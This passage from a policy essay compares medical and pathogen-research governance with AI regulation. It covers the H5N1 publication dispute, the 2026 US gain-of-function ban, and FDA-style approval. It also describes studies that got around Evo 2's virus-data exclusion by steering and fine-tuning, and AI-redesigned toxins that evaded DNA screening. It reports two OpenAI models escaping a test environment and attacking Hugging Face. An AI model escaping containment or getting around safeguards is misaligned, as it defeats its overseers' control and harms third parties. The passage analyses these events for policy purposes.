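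Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending the revised manuscript to *Science*, and he applied under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

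### Whether publication was worth the risk

Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that health officials needed to know what to look for. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said that the viruses then circulating needed very few mutations to gain the ability his team had studied. If officials could recognise those changes in a sample from a poultry farm, they might get an early warning. Peter Palese, a flu researcher in New York, pointed to the 1918 pandemic virus, which he and others had reconstructed and described in print in 2005. Publication had led more scientists to study the virus, and they found that existing drugs and vaccines gave some protection against it.

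Critics doubted that the findings would provide early warning, because many countries with infected poultry tested few samples and got the results late, and a virus might become transmissible through changes that neither team had found. They also worried that publishing the methods would encourage other laboratories to do similar work, increasing the number of places from which a virus might accidentally escape.

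In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have between a 1% and a 10% chance of causing one (1 − 0.9999^100 and 1 − 0.999^100). Fouchier calculated in reply that his own laboratory could expect such an accident only once in billions of years. The experts differ so much that decisions cannot rely heavily on either figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has the advantage of using records of real laboratory accidents, though most of those happened in laboratories with weaker precautions than Fouchier's.

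Nobody is known to have misused the two papers since 2012, and no outbreak has been traced to the altered viruses. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because even if the papers had created a 1% chance of disaster every year, the chance of no disaster in 14 years would be 87% (0.99^14).

The benefits of publication are real but hard to measure. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the findings in its list of worrying genetic changes in H5N1, and scientists have looked for such changes as the virus has spread, including in American dairy cattle since 2024. It is much harder to identify an outbreak that officials controlled better because the papers were public.

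The dispute probably changed how governments treat experiments more than how journals treat papers. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the viruses existed and the news was public, so it had only bad options. A funder can refuse to support an experiment before there is a dangerous result to withhold.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

The day before the board announced its votes, the US government introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. More rules followed in February 2013, a month after flu researchers ended their voluntary halt, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

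In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government set up a committee to review such proposals before funding them. The committee worked in private, and the public learned only from a 2019 report in *Science* that it had approved further flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

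In May 2024 the Biden administration brought dual-use research and the riskiest pathogen experiments under one policy. More studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but he was disappointed that the government still wouldn't give the public detailed information about the research it evaluated.

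The policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. Officials missed that deadline by more than ten months. The order also suspended federal funding for projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

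The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It supersedes the 2024 policy and the earlier rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Earlier rules relied heavily on lists of pathogens, whereas this one applies to any biological agent. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions:

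- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one.
- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", which can include the spread of hazardous information.

Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both criteria. If a project might meet both, an independent body has to review it first to make sure it doesn't. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

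Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, an American funder could no longer pay for the work that caused the 2011 dispute, though a Dutch funder still could.

Microbiologists object that the categories are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down some of this research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The 2025 suspension partly supports the complaint about breadth. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according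 to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

### The rules in December 2026

The ban is official policy, but the system for applying it appears to be unfinished. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements and the review body is running. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed no NIH guidance on the policy. The flagged projects therefore seem to be in their second year of suspension.

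The ban applies to federal funding. Universities that receive it must also report similar research that others pay for, but a company using only its own money is encouraged, not required, to follow the rules. The government would need a new law to stop privately funded work.

The policy contains little about publication. Researchers must warn a journal before submitting a paper if their safety plan requires it, and universities must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. Journal editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. The policy does not give the government a general power to stop a journal from printing a paper, so in another dispute like the one in 2011, the government would again have to rely largely on persuasion.

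Work done entirely on a computer is exempt from the ban, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor how AI is changing biology.

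### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

AI models trained on biological data raise the question of secrecy again, because a model can learn from thousands of results that look harmless individually. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, one of the largest of these models, developed with Nvidia and several universities. Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers published the weights, the code and the training data.

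Evo 2's training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. Its developers reported that the model consequently did poorly on human viruses. It did learn from viruses that infect bacteria, and in September 2025 researchers at Arc and Stanford announced that they had used Evo models to design about 300 complete viruses of this kind, of which 16 worked in the laboratory. These viruses can't infect people, but they show that such models can design a working virus.

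Other researchers soon tested how well the exclusion held:

- Zaixi Zhang and colleagues left the model as it was and tried to steer it with carefully chosen inputs. In *GeneBreaker* (2025) they report that the largest Evo 2 model produced sequences closely resembling known pathogens in up to 60% of attempts.
- James Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people. It then got better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It could also pick out variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, but only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.
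- Boyi Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could sometimes restore the missing knowledge quickly, and that the model's internal activity already held some useful signals about the excluded viruses.

The exclusion is therefore a weak safeguard against a skilled user, but the results don't show that Evo 2 can design a dangerous human virus. Zhang and colleagues compared sequences on a computer and did not grow any viruses. A sequence that resembles a known pathogen also gives an attacker little that public databases don't already contain.

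Those databases also make the safeguard weak, because anyone who wants to restore what Evo 2 lacks can download the genomes of human viruses from them for free, already sorted and labelled. Filtering held up better in O'Brien and colleagues' language models.

### Restricting a small part of the data

Proposals since 2025 have focused on data that is not yet public. A virus's genome doesn't reveal which changes would make the virus spread faster or escape a vaccine. To learn that, a model needs laboratory measurements linking many changes to their effects. The US National Academies judged in a March 2025 report that the data needed to design a new pandemic virus with AI did not yet exist. If that is still true, governments and funders can still decide on the rules before anyone produces the data.

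In February 2026 a group of researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, with the support of more than 100 scientists, proposed in *Science* that biological data be sorted into five levels of control, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all data would stay at the lowest level, open to everyone. The strictest controls would apply to new measurements of traits such as transmissibility in viruses that could cause a pandemic. Approved researchers could analyse restricted data, but only inside secure computer systems that prevent them from taking copies.

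This resembles the plan that failed in 2012, but it has a better chance of working. The sensitive part of a flu paper may fit into a few sentences, which one scientist can tell another in conversation. A dataset for training a model may contain many thousands of measurements, and it is of little use for training until someone has most of them.

Limited sharing is also now in use. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed them. Before publishing, the team spent months helping suppliers improve the software. It gave the most sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which decides who may see them. The journal accepted this arrangement, and anyone can read the article.

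Having one organisation vet requests for one paper tests the approach only on a small scale. A rule for datasets would need funders and databases in many countries to agree on what belongs at each level, and a single public copy of a dataset would defeat the restrictions on it. The rule could also slow vaccine designers, who need to know which changes let a virus escape immunity. Researchers in poorer countries, where new outbreaks often begin, might find it hardest to get approval.

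Partly for these reasons, some governments and companies put more effort into controlling materials. Someone who has designed a virus on a computer still has to obtain its DNA. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others asked Congress to make screening of DNA orders compulsory, according to Nextgov. By 13 July 2027, American researchers with NIH funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's new screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. Screening works even when the dangerous information is already public, but only if every supplier an attacker could find screens its orders.

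## Where the medical comparison holds and where it fails

Huang's comparison with medical research survives only in a reporter's paraphrase, so anyone who wants to test it has to supply the reasoning. One version that would support his conclusion is this:

1. Transparency and peer review make medicine safe.
2. AI resembles medicine in the ways that matter here.
3. So companies should develop AI in the open.

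If both premises were true, the conclusion would be reasonable but not certain, because two things can be alike in most ways and still differ in an important one.

### Whether openness makes medicine safe

Openness helps, as the discovery of the missing antidepressant trials showed. But with olaparib, the FDA found the problem in data that journal reviewers hadn't seen, and only the FDA could restrict the drug's use.

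Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, told Craven that drugmakers share such data with the FDA to get permission to sell their drugs, without expecting the agency to publish it. Ross still wants the agency's reviews to be easier to find.

American drug law developed in the same order. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by a policy research group, recounts that the medicine sulfanilamide elixir killed more than a hundred people. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit proof of safety to the FDA before selling a drug. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. It did not require the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals, or companies to share some of their data with the public, until 2007. The United States therefore required safety review almost 70 years before it required publication on this scale.

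A more accurate premise is that medicine is fairly safe because companies must give evidence to a regulator that can refuse approval, and that publication helps outsiders catch what the company and the regulator miss. This premise supports inspecting AI models before release, with publication as a second check, rather than developing them openly.

### Matching the practices

AI developers already do some things that resemble medical practice:

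| In medicine | Nearest practice in AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Published trial | Test results in a paper or system card | Partly. The developer usually chooses the tests and seldom faces a journal's referees |
| Registration before a trial starts | A safety framework that commits the company to certain tests | Poorly. No public registry would reveal a test that the company didn't report |
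| Ethics committee | Internal safety review | Poorly. The reviewers usually work for the developer, which can overrule them |
| Trials in phases | Early access for selected users | Partly. The number of users grows, but there is rarely a comparison group |
| Approval before sale | Voluntary government testing in the United States | No real counterpart, because developers don't need permission to release a model |
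| Recall or withdrawal | Switching off a closed model | Very well for closed models, but released weights have no counterpart |

Published trials and published AI tests differ partly in who decides what counts as success. Before a drug trial, FDA staff and the company agree on "end points", the outcomes that will show whether the drug worked. AI companies have tended to favour red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The AI Now Institute objects that this lets companies define their own measures, and that red teaming tests only for harm, not for whether the product does what its maker claims.

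A registry would be useful even if every published result were accurate. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing an unreliable safety test. A company that runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9^10), if the runs are independent. If a drug company tried this with registered trials, anyone could see that nine of them had no published results. AI developers may never do this, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

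Early access is also only partly like a trial phase. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*. Like a phase 1 trial, this kept the number of users small. But phase 1 researchers watch for harm to the people taking the drug, whereas Mythos's hacking ability mostly endangered people who weren't using it.

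Closed AI does better than medicine at withdrawing a product, because a developer can disable a model for every customer faster than any drugmaker could take back every pill. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had disabled both models for every customer.

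The episode is less reassuring as an example of good regulation. Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company disputed that a narrow flaw justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The government published no evaluation that would have let outsiders judge who was right.

### Which medical rule Huang can claim

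Medicine has rules about publishing research, approving products and handling dangerous experiments, and they lead to different conclusions about AI.

Under the publication rule, researchers should share their methods and results so that others can check them. This is a reason to publish papers like DeepSeek's on R1 and to release unfavourable test results. It isn't by itself a reason to release model weights, since AstraZeneca could publish the PROpel trial of olaparib without giving readers the drug.

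Premarket approval of drugs is a precedent for having a model tested before release by someone who can demand the developer's data and refuse permission. But it also allows a lot of secrecy. The FDA approved olaparib even though the exact process for making it is still confidential. A closed developer that showed a regulator everything and the public very little could claim to be following medicine's example with about as much justification as Huang.

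The rules on dual-use research support refusing to fund certain experiments and, occasionally, withholding a result. Applied to AI, they would favour withholding some dangerous training data from the public, and perhaps the weights of a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

Huang can cite medicine's publication rule to support his position, but he would have trouble citing premarket approval, because he has warned against restrictive rules and shared a letter asking for protections tied to demonstrated harms. Premarket approval requires a company to produce evidence of safety before its drug has harmed anyone outside a trial.

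Congress passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 after disasters, so he could reply that medicine also waited for demonstrated harms. But those laws then applied to every new drug, including drugs with no record of harm. The FDA had also refused to approve thalidomide when other countries allowed it, which spared many American families the birth defects it caused.

His worry about regulatory capture has some support from medicine. Drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and the AI Now Institute warns that the agency has to account to those companies for its budget, which gives them leverage over it. An AI regulator with the same arrangement would depend on a handful of very rich developers. That is a reason to fund the regulator differently, and perhaps to distrust the idea of having one, but rejecting a regulator would mean arguing that AI should avoid one of medicine's main safety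 practices.

Huang could also say that most AI models are less dangerous than drugs, so publishing them is enough. This is plausible for many models that businesses download today, but the argument then depends on the models being fairly harmless, and the comparison with medicine adds little to it. His December statement to Congress, in which he accepted "rigorous evaluation" for open and closed models, is closer to medical practice than what he said in Paris, especially if the evaluators could block a release.

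### A defined use

Researchers tested olaparib in prostate cancer by measuring how long men lived and how long their tumours took to grow. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose to be tested against. It may write a school timetable, translate a contract and look for security flaws in a bank's software, and its developer can't list every use in advance.

The FDA has met this problem with medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and published a discussion paper on them on 18 August 2026. Such devices can accept open-ended inputs, give variable answers and change after sale, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA is considering a competence assessment loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify. A device would first undergo standardised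 tests, and a clinical study would then confirm that it works as intended.

A medical licensing board checks a doctor's general competence rather than testing them on every possible patient. Supervisors then watch the doctor's early work, and the board can take the licence away. A similar system might suit a general model better than a drug trial does, but it would rely more on supervision after release. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. A developer that has released a model's weights can't offer that exchange, because it can't monitor private copies.

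Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes a possible voluntary scheme in which developers would send the FDA confidential information about their general models. The agency would still judge the medical device and not the general model inside it. Filing the information wouldn't authorise any medical use, and the device maker would have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

The lack of a defined use therefore badly weakens the comparison for judging whether a model is safe in general, but matters much less for judging whether it poses a particular danger. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used general models, yet it had a defined task, a comparison group and a countable outcome. A regulator could ask for evidence on a few such dangers without trying to test everything else. But it couldn't easily weigh those dangers against the benefits, as the FDA does when it accepts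 severe side effects from a cancer drug, because nobody knows how to add up the benefits of a general model.

### Who bears the risk

A patient who takes olaparib risks side effects in the hope of living longer, but someone who loses their savings because a criminal used AI gained nothing from that use and never agreed to the risk. The AI Now Institute makes a related distinction between the organisations that buy AI systems and the people those systems are used on.

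Medicine also allows some risks to strangers. Regulators approve antibiotics even though overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. But consent and personal benefit justify much of the risk that medicine allows, and they can't justify risks to strangers. For the misuse of AI models, the rules for dangerous pathogens, which exist mainly to protect people outside the laboratory, are therefore a better comparison than the rules for ordinary drugs.

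### Recall

Drug recalls are never complete, since some patients keep old pills at home. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. Still, a company can stop making a drug, and the remaining stock runs out or expires, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can keep them indefinitely and make more copies.

Suppose a product has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm a year. If its maker can withdraw it after one year, the expected harm is $50 million. If people keep using it for ten years, the expected harm is $500 million. A regulator who would accept the first figure might reasonably refuse the second, even though the product is equally dangerous on the day of release in both cases.

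Medicine's reasoning still applies, but it implies that more evidence should be required before releasing open weights, which is permanent, than before launching a closed service, which the developer can reverse. The difference is small for a model no more capable than those already available for download.

### Publishing the formula and distributing the product

The patent on olaparib describes how to make the drug, but a patient still needs a manufacturer to produce the tablets, a doctor to prescribe them and a pharmacist to dispense them. Each of them can notice if something is wrong. A developer that releases a model's weights distributes the product itself, and anyone can make unlimited copies without going through intermediaries like these.

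A closer equivalent in biology would be distributing samples of a live microbe, since anyone who receives one can grow more. Laboratories share microbes, which speeds up research, but they restrict who can receive dangerous ones.

Because of this difference, the fact that medicine publishes its research does not imply that developers should release weights. The case for publishing AI research is mostly unaffected. However, the distinction between publishing research and releasing a product is not always sharp. The Berkeley group's cheap reproduction of DeepSeek's result shows that a description is sometimes enough to make a modest version of the product. Medicine has the same problem with virus genomes, because a skilled laboratory can build a virus from its genome.

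### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Others had compared AI with drugs before Huang, usually to argue for requiring approval before release. In 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI projects, with independent audits and tests a model must pass before release. That December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe before sale*, which looks for lessons for general AI models in the FDA's methods. In *An FDA for AI?*, a Tech Policy Press interview about the study, a speaker explains that an approval gate gives the regulator valuable information before a risk spreads and makes the developer prove its product safe and effective. Without such a gate, the regulator has to find the evidence of danger itself.

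Supporters also doubt that voluntary promises are enough. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI companies have already broken some. An approval system would give them a stronger reason to comply, since a drug company can't sell a drug without satisfying the FDA. By contrast, the AI Now Institute notes that a large technology company can treat a fine as an ordinary cost.

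Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has long studied the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. A regulator would struggle to define the product, because developers and customers keep changing it. Some harms are so poorly understood that nobody can put probabilities on them. Risks can also spread from one system to others, and many companies may contribute to a single product. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation could reduce some of these problems.

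The AI Now Institute reached a similar view after bringing together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. It concluded that approval suits a finished application better than the general model underneath. A hospital's tool for reading scans, for example, has a purpose and a success rate. For the general model, the institute suggested drawing on financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a system. It also suggested requiring at least clear documentation, including of the training data. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

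This division of labour works well for faulty products but less well for misuse, because a criminal who downloads a model won't submit their use of it for approval. So anyone checking whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build has to check the general model.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval for frontier models and urges serious consideration of it, but it lists several preparations that should come before a regulator applies it.

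#### Cost and delay

The most common objection is that approval causes deaths by delaying useful products. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a sequel to a 2023 essay by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. It cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from this and related delays. The argument is that people blame officials when an approved drug kills someone, but not for deaths that an unapproved drug would have prevented.

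The essay compares the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often lasts. This is misleading because research and trials take up most of a drug's development time, and the FDA's review usually takes about a year or less. But a one-year review would still outlast many models. If a model stays competitive for 12 months, a 30-day review uses up about 8% of that time and a 90-day review about 25%.

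The harm from a delay also depends on what people use in the meantime. A heart patient without propranolol may have had no good alternative. A company waiting for a new AI model usually has the previous one, so it loses only the improvement. That loss could still be serious if the new model finds security holes that the old one misses.

The critics say that approval also favours large companies, which can pay for lawyers and wait for permission. The AI Now Institute agrees that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition between drugmakers. Developers of free open-weight models would find approval especially difficult, since they may have no sales to cover the cost of testing. The essay adds that requiring permission for a tool that produces text may violate the constitutional protection of free speech, an argument that does not apply to drugs.

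#### The lack of agreed tests

Critics of approval ask what "proven safe" would mean and who would decide. Developers who favour stronger oversight admit that they don't fully know. Anthropic (2026) calls the evaluation of frontier AI a young discipline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI plan by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, observes that most of what the plan needs doesn't exist yet, including definitions of the danger thresholds and institutions to assess models.

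According to the AI Now Institute, the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski has argued that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until a regulator gave drug companies a reason to find out. If she is right, it may be a mistake to wait for good tests before creating an AI regulator. But a regulator with poor tests can do harm by approving a dangerous model, because customers will trust a model more if it has official approval. That risk is a reason to start with the few dangers that people already know how to measure reasonably well.

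#### The American proposals of 2026

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government might issue an order requiring risky new models to be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" before release. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) also reports that the government's testing institute, CAISI, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

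The White House soon retreated. On 21 May, President Trump postponed signing the order, saying it might have been "a blocker" to America's lead over China. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), the draft was already voluntary and would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch. The version Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut this to a maximum of 30 days before release to other trusted partners. It also rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence.

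Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, argues that the plan never resembled the FDA. The FDA is a civilian agency. The public can comment on its rules and read its evaluations, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft gave classified testing to the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, and the signed order also has the agency's director decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. Some secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking ability, because a published test could show attackers what to try. But secrecy also removes the outside checks that caught so many problems in drug trials.

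The Fable 5 recall came ten days later. By July, after private talks with the government, Anthropic had restored the model with tighter safeguards. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, opposes drug-style approval because he expects it to favour established companies and punish the government's political opponents, but he thinks the current practice may be worse. A formal regulator would have to stay within limits set by Congress, publish its reasons and allow appeals, whereas nobody outside the talks knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or what made it safe enough to return. His argument is a good reason to write the rules down, even for people who want light rules.

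Dario Amodei compared AI with aviation instead. On 10 June, two days before the recall, he proposed that governments be able to stop dangerous AI systems much as they ground unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026). Qualified outsiders would test models for risks in biological weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control and automated AI research. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that he would limit the government's power to those four areas and add protections against political favouritism. This goes well beyond the transparency standard he wanted in 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, couldn't block a release.

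A comparison with aviation avoids one weakness of the comparison with drugs, because aviation rules protect people on the ground as well as passengers. It also suits closed models, since an authority can ground every aircraft of a faulty design, much as a developer can withdraw a closed model from all its users. It works no better than the comparison with drugs for weights that people have already downloaded, because nobody can reliably recall every copy.

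Enforcement would be harder for open models under either approach. The FDA can block a drug because companies need doctors, pharmacies and insurers to sell it, and the AI Now Institute finds no similar point of control for AI. An American regulator could stop OpenAI from offering a model to Americans, but Moonshot could still publish its models' weights from Beijing. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, raised this problem in May, when he predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. The government could forbid American companies to host unapproved models, which would hinder most people who wanted to run a model as large as Kimi K3. But the ban would do little about smaller models that run on a single computer, or about hosts in other countries.

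## Disclosure, outside testing and the law

Drug companies show regulators evidence that they keep from the public, and AI developers can do something similar. A developer that wants neither to put a model's weights online nor to keep everything secret has four main options:

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who can verify it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk report | Everyone can read the developer's account of its tests | Nobody outside, unless they also get access | The model, and any tests the developer left out |
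| Confidential testing | A few testers study the model, sometimes including its weights | The testers | Whatever their contract forbids them to publish |
| Access for vetted researchers | Approved scientists investigate questions of their own | Other approved scientists | Usually the weights and the training data |
| Staged release | Selected partners see the model first, then customers, then everyone | A growing number of people | The weights, until the last stage |

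Risk reports, such as Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.6, reach the most people but let them check the least.

Confidential testers can learn much more than other testers, but the public usually gets only a summary of their findings. Testers can report that a model failed without explaining how to make it fail, so the risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to let a company suppress the result.

Vetted researchers may find faults that neither the developer nor its contractors thought to look for. They can use the model on the company's servers or download the weights under an agreement. Downloading gives them more freedom but creates more places from which the weights could leak. If 200 laboratories hold a copy and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63% (1 − 0.995^200).

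Casper and colleagues explain that a staged release lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before publishing the weights. This works only if the developer is willing to stop. If it has already decided to publish the weights regardless of what the earlier stages reveal, staging gives defenders some time to prepare, but the evidence won't affect the decision.

### How independent the testers are

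The usual objection to these arrangements is that the developer chooses its own testers. Suppose three firms could test a model, with 90%, 70% and 50% chances of catching a dangerous flaw. If a regulator assigned the firm by lottery, the chance of missing the flaw would be 30%. If the developer picked the weakest firm, it would be 50%. The developer could make that choice without meaning to hide anything, because the weakest firm may also be the cheapest and quickest. A firm that hopes for another contract also has a reason to word its findings gently.

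Developers can fairly reply that few groups are able to test a frontier model, and that a respected one would ruin its reputation by approving something dangerous. But neither point is a reason to let the developer choose the tester. A regulator could assign testers from those same few groups, much as a journal editor assigns referees, and pay them from a fee charged to all developers.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. This could fix a weakness of ordinary testing, which often starts when a model is nearly ready for release, after some dangers have already appeared. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. An evaluator watching OpenAI's internal tests might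 have noticed the danger sooner than one who received a finished model.

Embedded evaluators also rely heavily on the host company, which controls their access to its computers, staff and records. Their independence will depend on who selects and pays them, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and whether they can delay a release. The companies could help outsiders judge this by publishing the evaluators' contracts. By December the promises were at most three months old, too recent for anyone to know whether the arrangement would survive a serious disagreement.

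Government testers don't rely on developers for contracts, but they can face tight budgets and political pressure. The American testing institute, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the institute more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

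AISI, the British institute, depends on the cooperation of American companies. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October 2026, Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* relayed a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request.

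Researchers can test released weights without permission from a developer or a government, which is an advantage for Huang's side. But this testing happens after the weights are out, so a bad result can't affect the release.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the risk framework by Tse and colleagues. They adapted it from an earlier framework for AI models in general, which relied on checking users' identities, filtering their requests and controlling where the model runs. A developer that releases weights can do none of these things afterwards, so Tse and colleagues move most of the work to the period before release. They divide it into six stages:

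1. **Identify the risks.** The developer considers misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control over AI systems, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.
2. **Set thresholds.** "Red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking and biology, and "yellow lines" mark early warnings.
3. **Analyse the model.** Before training, the developer estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, testers try to alter it as an attacker would and compare the result with existing tools and closed models.
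4. **Decide about release.** The developer publishes the weights of a model in the green zone, restricts or stages the release of one in the yellow zone, and suspends the release of one in the red zone.
5. **Reduce the risk.** The main measures come early, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. After release, websites that host the model can check who downloads it and watch for abuse.
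6. **Assign responsibility.** The developer sets up review committees and emergency plans. Companies that adapt or host the model need their own.

The thresholds are stricter for open models than for closed ones because Tse and colleagues judge an open model by what a well-funded group could make it do through fine-tuning. A closed model can be judged as the company sells it, with its filters and monitoring in place. Suppose developers scored danger from 0 to 100 and set the limit at 60. A closed model that scores 70 without safeguards and 40 with them would pass, if the safeguards held. An open model that scores 55 as released but 65 after fine-tuning would fail.

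In the actual framework, Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four factors together without scoring them: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The model crosses a threshold when the first three outweigh the fourth. Two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer eager to release could justify doing so with an optimistic estimate of how well society can withstand the harm.

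The fourth factor is especially hard to apply to open weights. Tse and colleagues say that whether an ability is acceptable may depend on how resilient "the receiving society" is, but an open release reaches every society at once. A model might be fairly safe in a country where every DNA supplier screens its orders and much less safe in one where none do. The cautious approach would be to judge a release by the least prepared countries it will reach, but that could rule out many models that would do little harm elsewhere.

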